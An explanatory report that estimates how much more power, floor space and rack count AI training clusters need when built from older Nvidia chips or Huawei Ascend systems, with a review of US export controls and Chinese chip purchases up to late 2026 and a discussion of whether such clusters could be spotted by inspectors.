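# AI training clusters built from older or domestic chips: how much larger they are, and whether that makes them easier to find

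## Who has to train on older or domestic chips, and how is the difference measured?

An AI training cluster is a large group of computers that work together to train one AI model. The arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are processors built for training and running such models. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, and the leading Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend line. Each server holds several accelerators, and the servers are stacked in racks, cabinets a little taller than a person. A fast network links the racks because the accelerators have to exchange intermediate results at every step of the training, and a cooling system removes the heat. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of accelerators for weeks or months.

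A big site needs high-voltage lines, a substation and backup generators. Almost all the electricity a cluster uses becomes heat, so the site also needs rows of chillers or cooling towers with access to the outside air. This equipment is hard to put under a roof, and satellite images show much of it. Thermal cameras can also pick up the warm exhaust, and the grid operator knows the load. The most important measure here is IT power, which is the electricity the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and losses in the building. The number of racks also matters because it largely determines the floor space.

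Some developers cannot buy the newest accelerators because export rules or their own government prevent it. They train on older or reduced-performance Nvidia chips, or on domestic chips such as the Ascend. These chips do less computing per watt and per rack, so the same training run needs more power, cooling and floor space. Most of these developers have no reason to mind if others can see the larger cluster, but its visibility would matter a great deal to a state that wanted to cheat on an agreement to limit its training runs, and to the inspectors trying to catch it.

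### How US law sorts chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, sorts accelerators mainly by two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If a chip supports several number formats, BIS uses the highest result. Nvidia rates its H100, the flagship it announced in 2022, at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, which is about 19 for the H100.

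The first controls, of October 2022, restricted a chip only if it was fast and could also exchange data with other chips at a high rate. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. A year later BIS closed that gap. According to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, the revised rule dropped the link-speed test and restricted any chip that exceeded either the performance threshold or a new density threshold. The density test also prevents a manufacturer from avoiding the controls by selling one powerful design as several small chips that each stay under the performance limit.

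| Control tier, October 2023 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had a TPP just under 2,400 and a density of about 2.9, which put it narrowly outside every row of the table.

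Neither measure includes electricity use. BIS limits computing performance per chip and per square millimetre of chip area, and the extra power a restricted developer needs is a by-product of those limits. A chip that falls below the thresholds may use little or much energy per operation, so its TPP is a poor guide to how large a cluster built from it would be.

### What China could buy, October 2022 to December 2026

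The 2022 rule cut China off from the A100 and H100, and the 2023 revision added the A800 and H800. From November 2023, BIS also required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS restated this requirement in May 2026, after doubts arose about which rules it still enforced.

The H20 remained on sale until April 2025, when the Trump administration halted exports. The administration reversed course three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It attached a 15% export fee, and Beijing responded by keeping the H20 out and telling firms to favour Huawei, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. In November 2025 the Chinese government went further, requiring new data centres with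 any state funding to use domestic AI chips and those less than 30% complete to remove installed foreign chips or cancel their orders, according to Reuters' sources cited in Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025).

The US government, by contrast, agreed late in 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the H100's computing speed and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on January 15, 2026, by moving license applications for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. (Most of that bandwidth comes from high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most leading accelerators and that Chinese manufacturers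 struggle to produce in volume.) Exporters could ship to China and Macau at most half as many units as they had shipped to US customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples of each shipment. Routing the chips through the United States also let the government collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

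That same month, Chinese officials asked some firms to halt their H200 orders, according to a report by The Information relayed in Nusca (2026), *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*. HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports* reports that customs officers had instructions to turn the chips away and that firms were to buy them only when absolutely necessary.

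In July, China softened its position and let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek apply to buy H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, with a possible total below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw the purchases as a temporary fix for a shortage of training capacity, with self-sufficiency still the goal. A US official told Congress on July 14 that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had only about 10,000 each, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

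Those 10,000 chips were a fraction of what US licences permitted. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put the permitted number at up to 100,000 per company, most of which were to stay outside the mainland. The Hong Kong financial daily 信報財經新聞, citing the Financial Times in *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, reported that regulators would let firms install the chips in Hong Kong, where data-centre space and power are short.

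Sales then stopped. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company's forecasts no longer included licensed sales of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports $2.4 billion in third-quarter sales of such products to China. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that would be around 80,000 H200s, four times the number Reuters had counted in August. Later shipments and deliveries to Hong Kong may explain the gap, but either way Chinese firms now hold a sizeable stock of older Nvidia chips they can keep using.

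Two days after Kress spoke, a new BIS rule took effect that restricts another source of computing, the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers had been renting in foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries with computing above a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s, very few by the standards of frontier training. Data centres networked to work as a unit count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting one customer's computing among several buildings. Operators already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Most exports of advanced chips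 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer has a US parent.

Tencent is considering moving up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story of December 2. None of the three has settled on an amount, because they do not yet know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule. They may also be unable to buy enough domestic chips, because output cannot keep pace with demand. SMIC, China's top contract chipmaker, faces limits on expansion, and Taiwan's TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers.

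### Open users, smugglers and hidden clusters

Most organisations that train on Ascend chips do so openly. Tencent expects Huawei to remain its largest domestic supplier in 2027. ByteDance buys from Huawei and from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, while Alibaba is investing more in T-Head, its own chip unit. A larger cluster costs these firms more and takes longer to build, but they have no inspectors to evade, so an Ascend site on a satellite image is not a sign of wrongdoing.

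Other developers obtain controlled chips unlawfully. The most prominent suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese customers with computing from data centres in Southeast Asia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reported that the company is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. A smuggler has to conceal the purchase, but the building may stand in the open with an ordinary permit. The chips may also be the best on the market, in which case the cluster needs no more power than a lawful buyer's would.

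It is unclear whether renting computing abroad is lawful in some cases. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, though the article does not list the signs. An export lawyer it cites thinks the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. BIS asserts in its November rule that some earlier arrangements of this kind already broke the law, but Morrison Foerster calls this claim contestable.

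A hidden cluster is a separate case, in which the operator, a state or a company, conceals the building itself from a party trying to verify a rule or an agreement. The operator might use smuggled Blackwells, old H800s or Ascends, and the choice affects how much power use it has to explain away. The reporting on Chinese chip purchases describes open users and suspected smugglers, so claims about hidden clusters have to be inferred from sites that nobody was hiding.

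### Units for comparing clusters

Engineers measure training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on non-integer numbers, and chip speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A chip never reaches its rated speed for long, because it has to wait for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of a cluster's rated speed that a training run turns into useful computation. A cluster of 10,000 H100s is rated at about 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, it would complete roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. At 20%, the same work would take 180 days. Nvidia lists its eight-GPU H100 server at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's IT power would be near 13 megawatts before counting network and storage.

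A chip's speed rating depends on the number format. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits and is the usual format for training. FP8 uses 8 bits, which roughly doubles the speed on chips that support it but reduces precision, a loss developers have learned to manage for much of a training run. INT8 also uses 8 bits but holds only whole numbers. It is used mostly to run finished models, and strictly speaking its ratings are not in FLOP/s. Comparing one chip's INT8 rating with another's BF16 rating overstates the first chip's relative speed by about a factor of two. Some Nvidia datasheets double the rating again for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros in a fixed pattern, but training seldom benefits from this.

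A common way to add up different kinds of chips is to count them in H100-equivalents, which are a chip's rated speed divided by that of one H100 in a stated number format. The format has to be stated because it can change the result. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, counts as 0.32 of an H100 in BF16. But the A100 has no FP8 hardware, so a run that uses FP8 on the H100 has to use BF16 on the A100, and the figure falls to 0.16.

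Which of two chips ranks higher can depend on the number format used for training. Suppose one chip reaches 800 trillion operations per second in BF16 and lacks FP8, while another reaches 500 trillion in BF16 and 1,000 trillion in FP8. In BF16, the first is worth 0.81 H100s and the second 0.51. For a run in FP8, the first must still use BF16 and drops to 0.40, while the second stays at 0.51. The H100-equivalent also measures only theoretical peak speed, so it ignores memory, networking and software, which all affect utilisation.

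It is better to compare whole clusters against a complete system that a developer without restrictions could buy. The reference system here is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs. The power ratio is the IT power that a run needs on the restricted chips divided by what it needs on the reference system in the same number of days. If a run would take 50 megawatts on GB200 racks and the ratio is 3, the restricted developer would need 150 megawatts. The rack ratio makes the same comparison for the number of racks. The two ratios can differ widely because a designer can choose how tightly to pack chips into a rack, whatever their efficiency. The number of days has to be fixed because a restricted developer willing to wait three times as long could do the same run on 50 megawatts.

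## How does a less efficient chip change the size of a cluster for the same run?

A training run takes the same number of operations on any chip. The extra power a restricted developer needs therefore depends on each system's rated speed per watt and on the share of that speed the run can use.

### The formulas

Call the total computation C (in FLOP), the time allowed T (in seconds) and the utilisation U. The cluster has to do useful work at a rate of C ÷ T, so the developer has to install

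rated speed = C ÷ (T × U)

If the system delivers E FLOP/s of rated speed per watt, the cluster's IT power is

IT power = C ÷ (T × U × E)

In the power ratio, C and T cancel because both clusters do the same run in the same time:

power ratio = (E reference ÷ E restricted) × (U reference ÷ U restricted)

Suppose the restricted system can do half as much computation per watt and reaches 30% utilisation where the reference system reaches 40%. It then needs 2 × 1.33, or about 2.7, times as much power for the same run. This ratio is the same for runs of any size, so the extra power grows with the run. A run that takes 5 megawatts on the reference system would need about 8 more, while a 500-megawatt run would need over 800 more.

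The rack ratio has the same form, with D, the rated speed per rack, in place of E:

rack ratio = (D reference ÷ D restricted) × (U reference ÷ U restricted)

Speed per rack is speed per watt multiplied by watts per rack, which links the two ratios:

rack ratio = power ratio × (watts per reference rack ÷ watts per restricted rack)

The last factor depends largely on cooling. Data centres that do not run AI commonly use about 10 kilowatts per rack, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. If a developer spread Blackwell GPUs thinly enough to stay at that level, the power ratio would still be about 1, but the rack ratio would be above 14 because the reference rack draws around 145 kilowatts.

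### A run of 10^26 FLOP

The run in this example uses 10^26 FLOP over 100 days, with BF16 numbers at 40% utilisation. That is a little over three times the computation that 10,000 H100s would complete in 90 days at the same utilisation. The restricted developer uses Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists the Huawei system at 300 PFLOP/s and 559 kilowatts, and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 at 180 PFLOP/s and 145 kilowatts (one PFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s). Both are rated "dense" speeds, which exclude the doubling for sparse calculations.

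To finish the run in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the cluster has to do useful work at 1.16 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, it needs a rated speed of 2.89 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 28,900 PFLOP/s. That takes 161 reference racks at 180 PFLOP/s each, which draw 23 megawatts in total. With Huawei systems at 300 PFLOP/s each, it takes 97 systems containing about 37,000 chips, which draw 54 megawatts in total.

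Ascend chips may not reach the same utilisation as Nvidia's, so the last column of the table repeats the calculation with 30% utilisation for the Huawei chips. At that rate, the developer has to install a third more of everything.

| 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, BF16 | GB200 NVL72, 40% | CloudMatrix 384, 40% | CloudMatrix 384, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated speed needed (PFLOP/s) | 28,900 | 28,900 | 38,600 |
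| Complete systems | 161 | 97 | 129 |
| Accelerators | 11,592 | 37,248 | 49,536 |
| Racks | 161 | 1,552 | 2,064 |
| IT power (megawatts) | 23 | 54 | 72 |
| Power ratio | 1 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Rack ratio | 1 | 9.6 | 12.8 |

The 30% case assumes that the cluster always draws its full rated power. A chip waiting for data uses less electricity than a busy one, so the average draw would probably be below 72 megawatts. The developer would still have to buy all 129 systems and provide enough power and cooling for when they are all busy.

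### Why the rack count grows faster than the power

The Huawei cluster needs 2.3 times as much power as the Nvidia cluster but 9.6 times as many racks. A CloudMatrix system averages about 35 kilowatts per rack, roughly a quarter of what the Nvidia rack draws. Four of its 16 racks hold only network switches, which further lowers the average speed per rack.

Huawei lists its newer 64-chip Atlas 950 cabinet at 31.1 PFLOP/s in BF16 and about 100 kilowatts. At equal utilisation, the rack ratio falls to 5.8, not counting any separate switch cabinets, because each cabinet does more work than a CloudMatrix rack. The power ratio rises to about 4.0 because the cabinet does less BF16 work per watt. The true power ratio may be lower, since Huawei also gives 100 kilowatts as the capacity of the cabinet's power supply, and normal use may be below that.

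The rack count is only a rough guide to floor space. The server maker HPE's rack for the GB300 NVL72, the successor to the reference system, covers 0.64 square metres, and Huawei's Atlas 950 cabinet covers 0.84. Aisles and cooling equipment usually take up more room than the racks. If each rack needs three square metres in total, the reference cluster would need about 500 square metres and the CloudMatrix cluster about 4,700, or two-thirds of a football pitch, so either could fit in an ordinary warehouse.

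A site's chillers, generators and substations have to match its power draw, regardless of how many racks it has. An observer looking at the outdoor equipment would therefore see a site built for about 2.3 times the load, even though the hall holds almost ten times as many racks.

### How reliable the inputs are

NVIDIA (2026) lists 5 PFLOP/s per GPU in BF16 with sparsity and half that without it, so the reference rack's 72 GPUs reach 180 PFLOP/s without sparsity. The 360 PFLOP/s that NVIDIA advertises for the whole rack assumes sparsity, and comparing it with Huawei's dense 300 PFLOP/s would wrongly double the power ratio.

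The rack's power is less certain, partly because published figures include different equipment. HPE puts the rack alone at 132 kilowatts. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, in *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, gives 1.87 kilowatts per GPU including the host processor, network cards and a share of cooling, or about 135 kilowatts per rack. NVIDIA (2025) allows 1.2 megawatts in its design for large installations for eight racks and the network that joins them, or 150 kilowatts per rack.

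Data from a working site suggests slightly higher power per rack. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX reported in a securities filing that its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis has about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch interprets this as the power of the servers alone, which would be 137 kilowatts for every 72 GPUs. Adding Epoch's 14% allowance for switches and other IT equipment brings it to 157 kilowatts. If each rack draws 132 to 157 kilowatts, the reference cluster would draw 21 to 25 megawatts, and the power ratio would fall from 2.5 to 2.1 across that range. The lower ratios are fairer because the 559 kilowatts for CloudMatrix include networking and storage.

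Huawei's CloudMatrix384 has 384 chips that each perform 780 trillion operations per second, for a total of 300 PFLOP/s. Lockwood, who maintains a reference page on Ascend hardware, traces the total to a September 2025 keynote by Huawei's Eric Xu. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper on the system, confirms that it has 12 racks of chips and four of switches.

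The 559-kilowatt figure is the weakest input because it comes from one outside estimate of the system's power budget, which Tom's Hardware took from SemiAnalysis's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). Tom's Hardware reports that CloudMatrix uses 3.9 times the power of a GB200 rack and 2.3 times the power per FLOP, while the SemiAnalysis article now gives 4.1 and 2.5. A lower figure for the Nvidia rack would explain the change, since 559 is about 4.1 times SemiAnalysis's current figure of 135 kilowatts. If the true CloudMatrix figure were 10% higher or lower, the power ratio would be too.

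Estimates for whole sites give a similar result. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts of IT power, or 476 per megawatt. Colossus 2 has 1.11 million on 946 megawatts, or about 1,175 per megawatt, 2.5 times as many. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch bases its estimate of Horinger's computing partly on the chips' published efficiency. The sites also contain a mix of chips, including the older Ascend 910B at Horinger and the newer Blackwell Ultra at Colossus 2.

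### The effect of 8-bit training

The example run uses BF16, which favours Huawei because the Ascend 910C supports BF16 and INT8 but has no FP8 hardware, whereas a Blackwell GPU runs twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16. If the unrestricted developer trained entirely in FP8 at 40% utilisation, it would need only 81 racks and 12 megawatts. The CloudMatrix cluster would still need 54 megawatts, so it would use 4.6 times as much power and 19 times as many racks, double the ratios for BF16.

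Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how Epoch estimates data-centre capacity, says that most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), to the best of Epoch's knowledge. So 2.3 is a low estimate for a comparison with the best current practice. But 4.6 is probably too high, because developers keep some steps of an FP8 run in more precise formats, and those steps do not speed up.

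INT8 could in principle close part of the gap. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, written by the system's designers, argues that INT8 makes the Ascend about as efficient as a chip with FP8 hardware. But the paper is about running finished models. INT8's whole numbers are much harder to use in training, where the values cover a far wider range.

### What cooling and other overheads add

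Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures overhead as a facility's total power divided by its IT power. For sites at full load, Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. With those values, the reference cluster, which uses 23 megawatts of IT power, needs 28 to 33 megawatts for the whole facility. The CloudMatrix cluster needs 65 to 76 megawatts, or 87 to 101 at 30% utilisation.

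If both developers have the same PUE, the power ratio does not change. The ratio rises if the restricted developer's building is less efficient, for example because it uses air cooling, which tends to need more power than evaporating water. With a PUE of 1.4 against 1.2 for the reference site, the ratio for total facility power rises from 2.3 to 2.7.

Overheads inside the IT equipment are larger still, so the power rating of the chips alone understates a cluster's size. In a breakdown based on the GB200, Epoch AI multiplies the power of the GPUs by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other IT equipment and by 1.4 for the building, which gives a combined factor of 2.44. The 11,592 GPUs in the reference cluster draw up to 1,200 watts each, or 14 megawatts in total, so the whole site would need 34 megawatts. This is close to the 33 megawatts that the 145-kilowatt rack figure gives at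 the same PUE.

Builders also install more electrical capacity than the computers normally use. HPE rates the GB300 rack at 132 kilowatts, with peaks near 155, and advises customers to install wiring for 192. Estimating the computers' power draw from a site's electrical capacity can therefore give too high a figure.

### Trading time for size

A developer can also make the cluster smaller by waiting longer. Multiplying IT power by time gives the energy for the run:

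energy = C ÷ (U × E)

Doubling the training time, T, halves the cluster but leaves the energy unchanged, because T cancels out. Over 200 days, the reference cluster would shrink to 81 racks and 12 megawatts, and the CloudMatrix cluster to 49 systems and 27 megawatts. At equal utilisation, a run of any length would use about 56 gigawatt-hours on the reference system and 130 on CloudMatrix. These totals assume full power throughout. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres use 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, so the real totals could be lower.

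At equal utilisation, the Huawei user could keep to the reference cluster's 23 megawatts by taking about 230 days instead of 100, or about 310 days at 30% utilisation. A CloudMatrix cluster that matched the reference cluster's rack count, about 160, would have only ten systems and draw less than 6 megawatts. The run would then take more than two and a half years, by which time the operator could probably have bought better chips and started again.

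In practice, a slower run on a smaller cluster might use slightly less energy, because fewer chips have to exchange results and utilisation is often higher. But the run would also occupy the hardware for longer. In a year, the reference cluster could complete three such runs, while a CloudMatrix cluster with the same power would complete one and a little over half of the next. A developer that needs only a single model by a distant date can accept this, but one that wants to keep pace with unrestricted rivals has to build the larger cluster.

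## How much larger is a cluster of older or reduced Nvidia chips?

Based on rated speeds, a cluster of H100s, H800s or H200s needs about 1.6 times as much power as the reference system for the same training run. The older A100 needs 3.2 times as much in BF16. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export limits, needs almost seven times as much. These chips usually come in servers of eight, and the ratios use the server's maximum power.

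### Speed and power of each chip

NVIDIA rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 400 watts, and NVIDIA (2020) gives its eight-chip server a maximum of 6.5 kilowatts. The server's data sheet advertises 5 PFLOP/s (quadrillion operations per second) of "AI" performance, but that includes the speedup from sparsity, since eight chips at 312 trillion make 2.5 PFLOP/s. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, lists the 5 PFLOP/s figure beside dense speeds for newer servers, which makes the A100 look about as efficient as the H200. The A100 does half as much BF16 work per watt as the H200.

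The H100 is more than three times as fast as the A100 and draws 75% more power. Part of the gain comes from a newer manufacturing process, 4-nanometre class instead of 7, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) shows. The H800 differs from the H100 only in its slower links and slower 64-bit arithmetic, according to a Lenovo Press guide to the plug-in card version. 64-bit arithmetic matters for scientific simulation but not for AI training. NVIDIA lists the same maximum power, 10.2 kilowatts, for the H200 and H100 servers.

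Official figures for the H20 are hard to find. A user who asked for a datasheet on Nvidia's developer forum was told to contact the sales team (*Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*). Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* lists the chip at 148 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 400 watts. The table's figure of 6.5 kilowatts for an H20 server is an assumption based on the A100 server, whose chips have the same power. If the rest of the server used as much power as in an H100 server, the total would be 7.8 kilowatts.

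| Chip | BF16 (trillion/s) | FP8 (trillion/s) | Chip power (W) | Eight-chip server (kW) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | none | 400 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| H100, H800 | 989 | 1,979 | 700 | 10.2 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 700 | 10.2 | 4.8 |
| H20 | 148 | 296 | 400 | 6.5 (estimate) | 4.0 |

Nvidia recommends four H100 servers per rack, according to an earlier IFP analysis of H20 exports. Such a rack holds 32 chips and draws 41 kilowatts. The next table assumes four servers per rack for every type of chip, so A100 and H20 racks draw 26 kilowatts each. Its last three columns apply the ratios to the example run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, in BF16 at 40% utilisation.

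| System | Power ratio, BF16 | Power ratio, FP8 | Rack ratio, BF16 | Chips for the run | Racks | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11,592 | 161 | 23 |
| H100, H800, H200 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 29,300 | 915 | 37 |
| A100 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 18 | 92,700 | 2,900 | 75 |
| H20 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 38 | 195,500 | 6,110 | 159 |

The A100's ratio doubles in the FP8 column because the chip has no FP8 hardware. The H800 shares the H100's row because its slower links don't affect its rated speed.

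Ratings for the chips alone give similar results. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists how many 16-bit operations each chip performs per joule. Nvidia's B200, the Blackwell chip, performs 1.6 times as many as the H100 and 2.9 times as many as the A100. The server-level ratio for the A100 is higher because the other parts of an A100 server use as much power as its chips.

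The server figures leave out storage and the switches between servers. If the reference rack stays at 145 kilowatts, adding Epoch AI's 14% allowance for such equipment would raise the H100's ratio to about 1.8 and the A100's to about 3.7.

### Why the H20 needs so much power

The H20's BF16 speed is 85% lower than the H100's, but its rated power is only 43% lower. Wccftech reports that the H20 has 78 active processor cores, 41% fewer than the 132 in the fastest H100, so most of the lost speed must come from slower arithmetic within each core. Nvidia kept the H100's full link speed and gave the H20 faster memory, and these parts probably account for much of the power it still uses.

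An H20 server does less BF16 work per watt than an A100 server, regardless of the estimate of server power. To match the A100 server, it would have to run on 3.1 kilowatts, but its eight chips alone have a combined rating of 3.2 kilowatts. Even the V100, a 2017 Nvidia chip that IFP says needs no export licence, has a power ratio of about 4.3 for 16-bit training, though its small memory would make a large run awkward.

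The H20 could reach higher utilisation, because a slow chip spends less of its time waiting for data. *Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism* (2025) tested a scheduling method that reduces the time chips sit idle during data exchanges. It helped much less on H20s than on A800s, the slow-link version of the A100, which the paper attributes mainly to the H20's slower arithmetic and faster links. But the H20 would need 84% utilisation to match an A100 cluster running at 40%, and even at 100% it could not match Huawei's CloudMatrix running at 40%.

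In FP8, the H20's ratio of 6.8 is so close to the A100's 6.5 that an H20 server using slightly less power would reverse the order. CloudMatrix, which like the A100 has to use BF16 instead, has a ratio of 4.6. An H20 cluster at about 60% utilisation would match a CloudMatrix cluster at 40%. So the H20 is clearly the worst of the three for BF16 training, but a developer skilled in FP8 might find little difference between them.

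Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model illustrates the delay. Training it took a reported 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and IFP thinks Tencent may have used H20s. IFP calculates that a cluster of 2,700 H20s would have needed four to nine months, depending on utilisation. That cluster would draw about 2.2 megawatts. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained a model of similar size in under two months on H800s that would draw about 2.6 megawatts.

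The H20 is good at running finished models. To produce each new piece of text, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory, so memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, put the H20 more than 20% ahead of the H100 at this task. An H20 server has 4.9 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth per watt, against 4.0 for the reference rack. Even if the server drew 7.8 kilowatts, their bandwidth per watt would be about equal. This comparison leaves out Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic and the fast links among the rack's 72 chips, both of which can help it run large models.

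Developers also generate a lot of text while training a model, both as synthetic training data and in reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers and learns from their scores. If half of the reference cluster's power went to generating text, at a ratio of about 1, and the other half to ordinary training, at a ratio of 6.8, the H20's overall ratio would be about 4. A developer with a mix of chips could also use H20s to generate text and keep its faster chips for ordinary training.

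### The H800's slower links and DeepSeek-V3

The chips in a server often split each layer of a model among themselves, a method called tensor parallelism. Each chip computes part of the layer, and they exchange results before starting on the next one. The H100's links are rated at 900 gigabytes per second and the H800's at 400, so the same exchange takes 2.25 times as long on H800s.

The slowdown depends on how much of the data exchange the chips can do while computing. If H100s spent 10% of each training step waiting for their links, the step would take 12.5% longer on H800s, and the power ratio would rise from 1.6 to 1.8. If the H100s spent 30% of the step waiting, the ratio would reach 2.2.

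Experiments in *Synergistic Tensor and Pipeline Parallelism*, apparently run on A800s, show how much these exchanges can slow training. With each layer of a 12-billion-parameter model split among four chips, the best schedule reached 49% utilisation. With eight chips per layer, utilisation fell to 36%. The links account for only part of the drop, because smaller pieces of a layer also use each chip less efficiently.

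DeepSeek largely avoided this problem when it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. Its engineers did not use tensor parallelism, and they had chips exchange data for one batch while computing on another. According to IFP, DeepSeek said the training took under two months on 2,048 H800s. That is 256 servers, which would fill 64 racks and draw about 2.6 megawatts. Twelve reference racks would have the same rated speed and draw about 1.7 megawatts.

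If DeepSeek-V3 took about as much computation as Hunyuan-Large, the cluster averaged at least 33% of its BF16 speed over 60 days. But DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in FP8, and the same estimate is only 17% of the cluster's FP8 rating. Slow links between chips may explain part of this low utilisation. However, DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network, and such models need a lot of communication on any hardware. Measuring how much the links slowed training would require repeating the run on H100s.

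The H800 case shows that good software can limit the performance lost to slow links enough to train a leading model. It is weaker evidence about much larger runs, in which data has to cross more servers and the network between them matters more.

### How much of the penalty the H200 removes

One H200 does as much BF16 or FP8 arithmetic as 6.7 H20s. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, puts the H200's processing power at over six times the H20's. Replacing H20s with H200s in the example run cuts IT power from 159 megawatts to 37.

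Comparing H200s with Huawei's chips is fairer, since a Chinese developer without H200s would probably buy Huawei's. At 40% utilisation, the CloudMatrix cluster for the example run draws 54 megawatts, 31 more than the reference cluster. The H200 cluster draws only 14 more than the reference cluster, so using H200s instead of CloudMatrix removes a little over half of the extra power. If every cluster that can use FP8 does so, the reference cluster needs 12 megawatts, the H200 cluster 19 and the CloudMatrix cluster still 54. Using H200s then removes about five-sixths of the extra power.

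Nvidia's marketing suggests a larger penalty for Hopper chips. Nvidia projects that its Blackwell-based GB200 system trains a model with 1.8 trillion parameters four times as fast as Hopper-based H100s, with about 32,800 chips on each side. Blackwell's rated speed is only 2.5 times Hopper's, so the projection implies that Blackwell also achieves more of its rated speed in practice, presumably because it links chips closely in larger groups. The H100 servers would draw about 42 megawatts and the GB200 racks 66. The GB200 system would therefore be four times as fast for 1.6 times the power, and H100s would need about 2.5 times as much power to match its speed.

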